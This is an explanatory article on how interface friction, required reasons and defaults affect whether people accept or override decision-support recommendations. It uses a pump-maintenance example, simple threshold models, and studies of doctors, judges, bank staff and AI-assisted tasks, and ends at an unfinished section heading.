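# Interface friction, defaults and required reasons for overriding decision-support recommendations

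## What an accept-or-reject screen asks of its user

Decision support is software that recommends an action, or warns against one, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Hospitals use it to check prescriptions, banks to flag payments that might be money laundering, and immigration offices to suggest which case an official should take up next. Students and programmers encounter it as AI-written suggestions that they can accept or reject. A decision against the system's advice is called an override. The system's designer chooses how users accept or override its advice, and the two seldom take the same effort. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction have studied how that difference affects people's decisions.

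### One recommendation, two paths

Suppose a water company runs software that monitors its pumping stations. A maintenance planner opens the day's list and sees "Replace the pump at station 14 this week" above two buttons, Accept and Reject. Clicking Accept sends a work order to the engineers and brings up the next item. Clicking Reject opens an empty text box headed "Reason (required)", and the Submit button stays grey until the planner types something.

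The planner knows that an engineer changed the pump's bearing on Monday and forgot to reset the vibration sensor, so the recommendation is probably wrong. Accepting it anyway takes one click. To reject it, the planner has to click Reject, click in the box, decide how to word the reason, type it and click Submit. Even a short reason like "bearing replaced monday sensor not reset" takes 40 key presses.

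In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published a way of estimating how long such a sequence takes a practised user. Their keystroke-level model adds up standard times: 1.1 seconds to point the mouse at something, 0.2 to click, 0.4 to move a hand between mouse and keyboard, 0.28 per key for someone who types 40 words a minute, and 1.35 for a moment of thought. By these figures, once the planner has read the recommendation, accepting takes 2.65 seconds and rejecting takes 18.6, including 11.2 for typing. The model's estimates are typically off by about a fifth. Its estimate for rejecting is surely too low, because a 1.35-second pause for thought suits a routine task, not explaining a judgement to a stranger.

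Friction is the time, clicks, typing or waiting that an interface adds to an action. The extra friction of declining is the effort of rejecting a recommendation minus the effort of accepting it, here about 16 seconds. It is negative when accepting takes more effort. A planner who rejects a dozen recommendations a day loses only about three minutes.

But to reject a recommendation, the planner also needs a reason they are willing to put in writing. "The reading looks odd to me" may be a good reason for doubt but awkward to file under one's own name. Accepting requires no reason, so a planner who clicks Accept without reading the recommendation leaves the same record as one who spent ten minutes in the pump's maintenance history.

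### What a designer can vary

The number of clicks is the obvious thing to change, though it depends on where the counting starts and stops. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how commercial AI writing assistants return a long list of revisions with a single prompt to apply them all. One click accepts the whole list, but a writer who wants only some of the revisions has to judge and act on each one.

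In some systems, accepting a recommendation takes more than one step. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that proposed drugs to family doctors for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Clicking "accept" only moved the proposed orders into a shopping cart, where the doctor still had to sign, hold or cancel them. Doctors signed no more than 39% of the orders they had placed this way for any type of drug.

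A required reason is an explanation that the user must type or pick from a list before the system lets an answer through. Picking takes much less effort than typing. If the water company replaced its text box with a drop-down menu, the time the planner needs to reject a recommendation would fall to about 7 seconds under the same model, and the planner would no longer have to find the words. In the kidney study, doctors who overrode the alert chose from five ready-made reasons, such as "will discuss with patient".

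The designer can also set a default, which is the option that takes effect if the person changes nothing. The pump screen has no default because neither button is pre-selected. The kidney alert opened with a drug order and a blood test already ticked, and a doctor who did not want one of them had to click "do not order".

A user may also never answer. If the planner goes home at five with station 14 still on the list, the company could let the recommendation lapse, carry it over to the morning, or send the work order anyway. Under a consent design the system acts only if a person approves, while under a veto design it acts unless a person objects in time. The AI coding assistant Copilot uses a consent design. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its inline suggestions, a suggested edit enters the programmer's file only if the programmer explicitly accepts it.

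Some systems require the user to respond to an alert. Strictly defined, a hard stop is an alert that the user cannot get past on the screen, so going ahead requires a phone call or a colleague with more authority. A user can get past a soft stop, though sometimes only by giving a reason. Samal and colleagues call their alert a hard stop because doctors could not close it without responding, but by the strict definition it was a soft stop. Besides accepting or overriding the advice, doctors could choose "remind me next visit", which required no reason. They overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. Doctors may have deferred because they were busy and wanted to consider the advice later. As the study acknowledges, they may also have done so to avoid giving a reason.

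Designers seem to pay less attention to how long users can reverse an answer. By the time a planner notices a mistaken click on Accept, the engineers may already have the work order. The time allowed can also differ between the two answers. *Automating the hostile environment*, an account of a UK Home Office immigration tool by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials have longer to change their answer after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

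Last, the planner's forty characters could go into a file that nobody opens, or into a weekly report that the planner's manager reads. A required reason becomes an accountable justification when the system places it in a record where colleagues can read it. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, designed one for antibiotic prescriptions. If a doctor leaves the box empty, the system adds the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" to the patient's record.

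### Who has to give the reason

The pump screen requires users to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation. The Home Office tool also requires officials to explain a rejection, but not an acceptance.

American banks work the other way round. Their monitoring software flags unusual transactions, and employees investigate each flag and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the council of US federal bank regulators (FFIEC), describes this process for bank examiners. Filing requires a written narrative, and under an older edition of the FFIEC manual, examiners check that narratives "clearly explain why the activity is suspicious". Dismissing a flag can require no writing. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, stated jointly with the bank regulators that no rule requires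 a bank to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously encouraged banks to document these decisions, and a bank may still require its employees to do so.

Some software experiments also require effort from users who accept a recommendation. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an interface that shows AI-written code but does not let the programmer use it until they have answered questions explaining the highlighted parts.

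That leaves two arrangements which treat both answers alike, and the table sets them beside the lopsided ones.

| Who must give a reason | A real example | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Copilot completing a programmer's description of a code change: per GitHub, the Tab key accepts the text and typing on rejects it | Close to zero |
| Those who reject | The Home Office immigration tool, as Privacy International describes it | Positive |
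| Those who accept | Bank employees, who write a narrative if they act on a flag and, under the rules FinCEN describes, need write nothing if they dismiss it | Negative |
| Both | Students in an experiment by Tao and colleagues, who justified each decision to take or refuse an AI writing suggestion | Close to zero, with both answers slower |

Declining takes roughly the same effort relative to accepting in the first and last rows, but the amount of friction is very different, so a designer who wants to treat the answers evenly still has to decide how much effort to ask for. The last column covers only effort at the screen. FFIEC tells examiners to review individual filing decisions, so a bank employee who dismisses a flag too lightly may face consequences months later.

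### What "override" means in a hospital

Much of the research on overrides comes from hospitals, where a typical alert appears after a doctor has chosen a drug and begun to order it, and recommends against that order. The water company's pump screen instead proposes something that nobody had planned to do.

In the one emergency department studied in *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, the software generates the alert before the doctor confirms the order. If the alert warns that two drugs interact, the doctor can resolve it only by replacing the drug; if it concerns the dose, changing the dose is enough. The doctor therefore has to stop or change something to follow the alert, but can override it by carrying on. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* defines an override as leaving the order unchanged. Because many doctors who seemed to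 comply later prescribed the same thing again, the study also counted any identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

As is usual, overriding the antibiotic alert of Persell and colleagues takes more work than following it. The alert appears when a doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis such as the common cold. A doctor who cancels the order doesn't have to explain why, but one who keeps it has to tick a box and is asked to write a reason.

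The antibiotic alert and the pump screen both require users to type a reason only when they reject the recommendation. In the clinic, rejecting it means prescribing a drug, while at the water company it means leaving a pump alone. If typing a reason makes people reject advice less often, the clinic will prescribe fewer drugs and the company will replace more pumps. Anyone who applies a result from one setting to the other has to check whether rejecting the advice means acting or doing nothing.

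Unlike most hospital alerts, the kidney alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart and proposed a new drug or a higher dose that the doctor had not yet ordered. Overriding it left the treatment unchanged, at least for the moment.

Override rates in hospitals look alarming partly because doctors have usually settled on a plan before an alert appears, and may have information that the software lacks. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. When clinicians and pharmacists reviewed the overrides, the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% in one study to 100% in another, so the override rate by itself doesn't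 mean much.

### Quality and direction

The central question about all these designs is when added effort changes the quality of a decision, and when it changes only the direction.

Suppose the pump screen shows the planner 100 recommendations in a month, and 20 of them are wrong. With two plain buttons, the planner rejects 16 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 8 of the right ones. That makes 12 errors: 4 needless replacements and 8 failing pumps left in place. The company then adds the text box to Reject.

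One possible result is that the planner now rejects 10 recommendations, down from 24. Of those 10, 9 are wrong and 1 is right. There are still 12 errors, but 11 of them are needless replacements and only 1 is a failing pump left in place. The planner is no better at spotting bad recommendations but has a higher decision threshold, which is how likely a recommendation must seem to be wrong before the planner takes the trouble to reject it.

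The empty box might instead prompt the planner to check the maintenance log. Suppose the planner then rejects 18 of the wrong recommendations and 4 of the right ones. The number of rejections has hardly changed, at 22, but the errors have halved to 6. The planner's discrimination has improved, which means they are better at separating wrong recommendations from right ones, whatever their threshold for rejecting.

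A change of direction can still be worthwhile. If a needless replacement wastes a day's work but a failed pump floods a street, the company should welcome the first result. In a system where bad recommendations do the greater harm, the same shift would be a reason to remove the text box.

Counting rejections is not enough to determine which kind of change has taken place. That requires finding out which recommendations were wrong, which is often slow or impossible in ordinary work. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by planting flawed suggestions among sound ones. Students who had to justify both accepting and rejecting suggestions adopted 41% of the flawed ones, compared with 65% among students who did not. They adopted the sound ones at about the same rate (86% compared with 81%), so the quality of their decisions was higher overall. However, many of the reasons they wrote were superficial,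 and the experiment did not establish why the requirement helped.

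## How extra effort changes the point at which a person declines

Suppose the planner at the water company thinks a recommendation to replace a pump is probably wrong but isn't certain, and rejecting it takes 16 seconds longer than accepting it. A short calculation shows how sure the planner has to be before rejecting it is worth the extra time.

### Working out the threshold

Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation causes a loss A, here the cost of a needless replacement. Rejecting a right one causes a loss R, the cost of leaving a failing pump in place. The planner feels only a share s of either loss. The share would be 1 for someone who owned the company, and may be close to 0 for a planner who never hears what happened to the pump. The effort of declining is k, in the same units as the losses.

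If the planner accepts, the loss they can expect to feel is spA. If they decline, it is s(1 − p)R, plus k, which they pay whether or not they turn out to be right. Declining is therefore the better choice when

p > (sR + k) / (s(A + R)).

The right-hand side, the decision threshold, equals R/(A + R) plus k/(s(A + R)), so friction affects only the second term. When k is zero, the threshold does not depend on s, so a planner who feels 1% of the losses declines at the same point as the owner would.

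The table takes both losses to be 10, which puts the threshold without friction at 0.5.

| Share of the loss felt (s) | Cost of declining (k) | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (10 + 1) / 20 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1 | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.0, so never declines |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | (1 − 0.5) / 2 | 0.25 |

An extra effort of 1 to decline barely moves the threshold for a planner who feels the whole loss. Half that effort moves it five times as far for a planner who feels a tenth of the loss. If the effort then doubles to 1, this second planner accepts even recommendations they know are wrong, because the effort of declining (k) is as large as the loss they feel from the error (sA). The same happens whenever k is greater than sA. If accepting takes more effort than declining, as when only accepting requires a written reason, k is negative and the planner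 rejects any recommendation with more than a one in four chance of being wrong.

So a small amount of friction matters most when the person deciding bears little of the loss. A 16-second text box can affect a planner's decision, even though 16 seconds is trivial next to the price of a pump, because the planner may personally face only a mild remark from an engineer if the company replaces the pump for nothing.

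The number of decisions that change also depends on how often the planner is unsure. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 affects only recommendations whose p lies between those values. If the planner nearly always knows whether a recommendation is right, that shift changes almost nothing, but a threshold of 1.0 stops them from correcting even obvious errors.

### Why the planner may stop checking

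The planner can often find out whether a recommendation is wrong, for instance by opening the maintenance log. Suppose a fraction q of recommendations is wrong, and a planner who doesn't check accepts them all. A perfect check lets the planner reject exactly the wrong ones. Each rejection avoids a felt loss of sA but takes effort k, so the check is worth q(sA − k) per recommendation.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and rejecting a wrong one avoids a loss of 10 (sA = 10). If declining takes no effort (k = 0), a check is worth 0.5 on average. If k rises to 6, it is worth 0.2. A planner for whom opening the log takes 0.3 in time and effort will check in the first case but not in the second. Over 100 recommendations, checking takes 30 in time and effort and avoids a loss of 50. At k = 6, rejecting the five wrong ones takes another 30, so the total of 60 exceeds the loss avoided.

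The planner reaches the text box only after checking a recommendation, but a planner who expects the box may decide that checking isn't worthwhile. Friction then raises the threshold for declining and also leaves the planner less able to tell which recommendations are wrong. The company's loss can be much larger than the planner's saving. If the planner feels only a tenth of the company's loss (s = 0.1), an error that feels like a loss of 10 costs the company 100, and five uncaught errors cost it 500.

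Putting the friction on accepting makes checking more worthwhile, up to a point. At k = −2, a check is worth 0.6. But if accepting takes enough effort, rejecting everything unread becomes a better option for the planner than accepting everything unread. With sR also at 10, this happens once k falls below −9. At k = −9.8, a check is worth only 0.19, and the planner again stops checking.

### When both answers need a reason

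If both answers require an equally long explanation, k is zero. By this reasoning, the explanations only waste time, because the planner should decide exactly as they would with two plain buttons.

Students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, however, adopted far fewer flawed writing suggestions when they had to justify both answers. The model can accommodate this result in two ways. Writing a reason may involve much of the work of checking. If the planner has to open the log to fill in either box, the remaining effort of checking might fall from 0.3 to 0.05, which makes a check worthwhile even at k = 6. Or the requirement may raise s, because a planner who expects a manager to read the explanation feels more of the loss from a mistake.

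Neither effect is likely if users can accept by typing only "agreed". Rejecting still takes a sentence, so k remains positive even though the two boxes look identical.

### A penalty that falls only on mistakes

The text box makes more work for the planner with every rejection, including the correct ones. Other downsides of declining come later, and only if the decision turns out badly. For example, a judge who frees a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime, but probably not otherwise.

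McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of penalty. In their example a judge either jails or releases a defendant, who may go on to miss court or commit a new crime. Let J be the loss from jailing someone who would have behaved, and F the loss from freeing someone who doesn't. The judge also suffers an extra penalty for a mistake that goes against the recommendation: D<sub>J</sub> for wrongly jailing and D<sub>F</sub> for wrongly freeing. The judge then jails anyone whose risk of misconduct exceeds

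- (J + D<sub>J</sub>) / (J + F + D<sub>J</sub>) if the algorithm recommended release;
- J / (J + F + D<sub>F</sub>) if it recommended jail.

If J = 10 and F = 30, a judge who faces no penalties would jail defendants whose risk is above 25%. If D<sub>J</sub> = 10 and D<sub>F</sub> = 40, the threshold rises to 40% after a recommendation to release and falls to 12.5% after a recommendation to jail. A defendant with a 20% risk is then jailed if the algorithm recommended jail and released if it recommended release. The judge's 20% estimate already accounts for any information in the recommendation, so the difference comes entirely from the fear of being wrong after going against it.

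In the notation of the pump example, both thresholds become (R + Δ) / (A + R + Δ), where Δ is the penalty for a mistaken rejection. With both losses at 10, a penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 0.67 and a penalty of 90 gives 0.91. The threshold never reaches 1, because someone who is certain that the recommendation is wrong expects no penalty for rejecting it. The main difference from the text box is that the text box can lead people to accept a known error. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost of deviating and obtain the formula above with s = 1. They find a flat cost less realistic for judges and doctors, but suited to cases where a designer imposes the cost whatever the outcome.

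The penalty may come from institutions. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is easier if the software agreed. The penalty may also be psychological. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses twice as strongly as gains, Δ equals R. The penalty needn't be the same in both directions, because a judge who jails a harmless person seldom hears about it, since nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released.

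Bail decisions in Kentucky offer some evidence that recommendations change the consequences of a mistake. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a law that took effect in June 2011. Judges could already hear each defendant's predicted risk level, and the law added a recommendation not to require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. To override it, a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to an official on the phone. For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, after an adjustment for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels.

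Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a release went wrong. This would lower A, the loss from accepting bad advice, rather than penalise rejection. If A falls from 10 to 5 while R stays at 10, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The explanation is plausible, but the requirement to give a spoken reason was introduced at the same time as the recommendation, so the results can't fully separate their effects.

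Elections also seem to change how judges weigh the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. One would expect this if public attention raised the penalty for wrongly freeing someone without helping judges tell who was dangerous.

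### When friction corrects a bias, and when silence helps

In the main model of McLaughlin and Spiess, the penalty can only make decisions worse, because the judge already gives each mistake its proper weight. They note that the penalty may help when the decision-maker starts out with the wrong weights.

The antibiotic alert from the previous section is a possible case. A doctor who withholds a drug on mistaken advice sees the harm to the patient, but one who prescribes a needless antibiotic feels almost none of the harm from drug resistance. Suppose each mistake does 10 units of harm, and the doctor feels all 10 from the first but only 2 from the second. Without friction, the doctor overrides the alert whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 2/12, or 17%. Friction that bothers the doctor as much as 4 units of harm raises the threshold to 6/12, or 50%, which is correct when both mistakes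 are equally harmful. To set this level of friction, the designer must know which way the doctor is biased and by how much.

Where the penalty does harm, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software sometimes withhold its advice. In a version of their example, the software and the judge each give a defendant a score between 0 and 1, and the risk of misconduct is the average of the two. Wrongly freeing someone is as bad as wrongly jailing them, so the judge should free anyone whose average is at most 0.5. A software score above 0.5 counts as advice to jail, and the judge feels twice the usual loss after wrongly freeing someone against that advice. The judge therefore frees those defendants only if their average is at most one third.

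When the software scores a defendant at 0.55, the judge should free them if the judge's own score is 0.45 or lower, but actually does so only at about 0.12 or lower. If the software withholds all scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the judge assumes a missing score is about 0.5 and frees anyone they themselves score at 0.5 or lower. This is slightly too lenient for the defendant at 0.55, but if the scores are evenly spread, the share of wrong decisions in the withheld band falls from about 17% to 5%. The judge loses little information because scores near the middle barely favor either decision. Without the penalty, withholding them would only make decisions worse.

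Some experimental evidence supports designing advice around the person who receives it. In a follow-up paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess found that people in an online experiment did better with recommendations built to complement their own information than with ones built to automate the decision.

The case for withholding is weaker in fact-checking. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge statements true or false with the help of an AI's probability estimate. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this effect was too small to outweigh the value of the information. For the cases left to people, the best policy was to show the estimate in full. Because participants saw a probability and not a recommended action, the result bears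 more on effort than on fear of blame. It suggests that a designer should have evidence of a harmful penalty before hiding anything.

### Whether people weigh effort this way

The formulas assume that people weigh effort against the consequences of a mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested that assumption in five studies with 731 online workers (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, helped by a simulated AI whose suggestions were wrong one time in five. The researchers measured over-reliance, meaning how often participants agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

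People over-relied on the AI more in harder mazes, where its suggestions took more work to check. When the AI highlighted its proposed route, people could see whether it ran through a wall, and over-reliance in the largest mazes fell. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and helped less. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced over-reliance. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the error obvious, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

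Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect. They also warn that mazes are low-stakes puzzles and that doctors or judges may make different trade-offs. The studies support the model's assumptions about checking and stakes, but they do not test k. Participants picked one of four exits whether or not they agreed with the AI, so declining took no extra clicks.

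In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 180 participants identified distorted images under a five-minute limit. They could accept the AI's answer immediately or go to a second screen and choose from 16 categories themselves. In the underlying model, a person accepts the AI's answer when its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus the ratio of effort to stakes. If a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and solving the task feels like a penny's worth of work, a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when they are up to 17 percentage points more accurate.

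Some participants received a bonus for correctly solving an image themselves. This rewarded declining the AI's answer, so it works much like the opposite of making declining take more effort. Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's answer 50.5% of the time. A flat bonus on every image cut this to 13.0%, and a bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence cut it to 19.9%.

Accuracy changed little, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but a difference of about one percentage point between groups of 60 is weak evidence. The gain from the targeted bonus was clearer on images where people tend to beat the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%.

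When participants received a flat bonus for declining the AI's answer, those who chose to solve an image submitted the AI's answer anyway 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted that they chose to solve images mainly for the money. The bonus changed whether participants chose to solve an image much more than it changed the quality of their answers.

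The most direct evidence on k comes from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which found that participants were less likely to correct an AI when doing so took extra effort.

### Pride, image and overconfidence

A planner who has clicked Accept two hundred times this week may be acting out of habit, without weighing the options. Even people who do weigh them may care about more than effort and mistakes.

People may decline a recommendation because they worry about how accepting it will look to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get further, better-paid work. When the evaluator could see how often workers changed their answer to match the AI, they did so 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator saw only their accuracy. Their final accuracy was also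 lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. The workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy, but they still worried that relying on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

The workers may have been right to worry. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they penalised three extra AI-assisted changes slightly more than one wrong answer, so accepting a recommendation was penalised about a third as much as a mistake. In the model, with both losses at 10 and fully felt, counting only clicks would put k at zero and the threshold for declining at 0.5. Including the penalty makes k roughly −3.3 and lowers the threshold to 0.33.

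Overconfidence can also distort p, which the model takes as given. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to the AI's estimate, almost entirely because they overrated their own information. Errors in combining the two accounted for at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers. Someone who puts the chance that a recommendation is wrong at 70% when it is really 50% will reject too many, even if rejecting takes no extra effort. Friction on rejecting could offset this by raising the threshold to 70%, but it would also discourage a colleague whose 70% estimate was accurate from rejecting.

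## Pre-selected answers and why people keep them

Suppose the water company adds a default to its pump screen. Each recommendation now opens with Accept already selected, and at five o'clock the system sends a work order for every item the planner hasn't changed. Under this veto design, the planner doesn't have to click anything to replace the pump at station 14, but must change the selection to keep it.

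In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson and colleagues discussed three reasons why people keep a pre-selected answer. The first is that changing it takes effort. The second is that the planner may read the pre-selection as a hint from the company that accepting is usually right, which psychologists call an implied endorsement. The third is that the pre-selected answer may become a reference point, so that the planner starts to think of the replacement as already going ahead and cancelling it feels like a loss.

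Each reason affects a different term in the model from the previous section. Effort adds to k, the burden of declining. An endorsement lowers p, the planner's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. A reference point works like the penalty Δ for a mistaken rejection. A company that wants more independent decisions needs to know which of these reasons is influencing its planners. Making Reject easier to click would reduce k, but would not affect a planner who believes head office wants the pumps replaced.

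### Separating effort, endorsement and reference points

Defaults can influence choices even when switching away from them takes very little effort. In experiments by Dinner and colleagues, people chose between energy-saving and traditional light bulbs, and the pre-selected bulb influenced their choices even though switching was easy. Thoughts that participants wrote down while deciding showed that the default also affected which bulb's merits came to mind first. Prompting people to consider the alternative first weakened the default's effect, as one would expect if the default had been acting as a reference point.

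Researchers can test for endorsement by varying what people believe about whoever set the default. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, found that people read a policymaker's choice of default as a sign of what the policymaker favours. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe a later study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them. Effort can't explain that result, since distrust doesn't change the number of clicks needed to override a default.

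Real policies sometimes vary the effort of opting out far more than experiments do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card. It later kept the same default but required a notarised statement, which meant a trip to a notary.

Time pressure also seems to make people keep defaults. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) pooled four experiments with four pilots and found that defaults had a larger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. This doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, because people in a hurry may keep the default to avoid work or because they take it as a hint about the right answer. But it suggests that a planner with 60 items to clear before five o'clock will keep more pre-selected answers than a planner with six.

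### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, this meant an increase of about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely, and chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in 10, and a clear negative effect in 2. Defaults were more effective in consumer choices and seemed less effective in environmental ones.

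Two trained coders then rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated high for endorsement or for the reference point, but not in studies rated high for effort. Effort may still matter, because the coders had to judge it from study descriptions and agreed only moderately, and, as Jachimowicz and colleagues point out, the studies hardly ever varied it systematically. Filling in a text box headed "Reason (required)" takes more effort than the usual click, so these experiments are a poor guide to its effect.

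### The dispute over publication bias

An average like 0.68 will be too high if researchers publish only their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim and fill, a method that looks for gaps in the pattern of results and estimates what the missing studies would have found. The method estimated larger effects for the missing studies, and including them raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution about their checks, which are less reliable when results vary this much.

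*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), a much broader meta-analysis, pooled more than 440 effects of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and clearer information. The average effect was 0.43, but three letters in the same journal disputed it.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for that bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, argued that low and negative results were missing from the data.

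The letters weakened the case for defaults less than the case for other nudges. For the group that includes defaults, Maier and colleagues estimated a corrected average of 0.12, but with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues were pessimistic about nudges but made an exception for defaults. They cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for that exception, so it isn't independent support. The trim-and-fill results may be more informative, because the correction cut the average for nudges in general to 0.08 but raised the average for defaults.

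Data Colada, a blog on research methods, called the averages meaningless, corrected or not, because they combine such different things. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) criticizes the corrections by Maier and by Szaszi for assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the effects in the data are positive. Researchers may have hidden a great many failures, or most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot, and the data alone can't show which. An analysis without the bell-curve assumption gave an average of 0.37 for the positive results.

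Newer estimates haven't settled the matter. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated 0.17, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a review of 14 earlier meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The review's corrected average was also indistinguishable from zero, and it found no reliable way to predict which nudges work.

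Estimates for defaults remain higher. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) puts their average effect at 0.58, though from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) describes a 2026 review of 110 studies on food choices. Average effects in that review were small, but defaults and changes in what was available consistently did better than information campaigns and labels.

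Defaults probably do work better than most nudges, then, but 27 percentage points is a poor forecast for any particular screen.

### Default orders in medicine

Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, reviewed 17 studies and found that changes to default settings consistently altered what doctors did, despite the doctors' expertise and the consequences for their patients. The size of the effect seems to depend on whether the doctors had a view of their own.

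Most doctors have little reason to object when the default is a generic drug rather than a branded one. In 2016, Patel and colleagues reported on a change to the prescribing screen across the University of Pennsylvania's health system. After the change, pharmacies would supply the generic version unless the doctor ticked a box labelled "dispense as written". The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, but few other explanations could account for so large a rise. Because a generic has the same active ingredient and the aim was to save money, the change in orders achieved nearly all of the intended result.

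The number of opioid tablets a patient needs is more a matter of judgement. Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied prescriptions after common outpatient operations when a hospital system lowered the pre-filled quantity from 30 tablets to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 to 20. The share of prescriptions for exactly 12 tablets rose from 2.1% to 24.6%, so surgeons still changed the default for most prescriptions. In a small sample, refill requests did not rise, which is weak evidence that patients weren't left in pain.

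Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomised the pre-filled number of tablets in two emergency departments, changing it every four weeks. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default added about 0.19 tablets to what doctors prescribed. A default of 15 instead of 5 would add about two tablets to the average prescription.

A trial by Courtright and colleagues, *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Hospitalized Older Patients With Serious Illness* (2024), also tracked patient outcomes. Eleven US hospitals switched, in random order, to a system that automatically ordered a palliative-care consultation unless the doctor cancelled it. Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and help patients decide which treatments they want. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure.

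With the default, 43.9% of patients had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and they had it more than a day earlier. Length of hospital stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change, and deaths in hospital were similar. More patients were discharged with a do-not-resuscitate order, and more went into hospice care. These changes may well be what the patients wanted, but the figures don't measure that.

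The default made consultations more than two and a half times as common, but more than half of the patients still never had one. An automatic order still depends on a specialist having time to visit. Results elsewhere also vary widely. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk to patients about their goals of care, found that the nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by about 4 on average. In a new setting, the predicted effect ranged from multiplying the odds by 0.37, a marked decrease, to multiplying them by 47.

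### A ticked box that doctors still overrode

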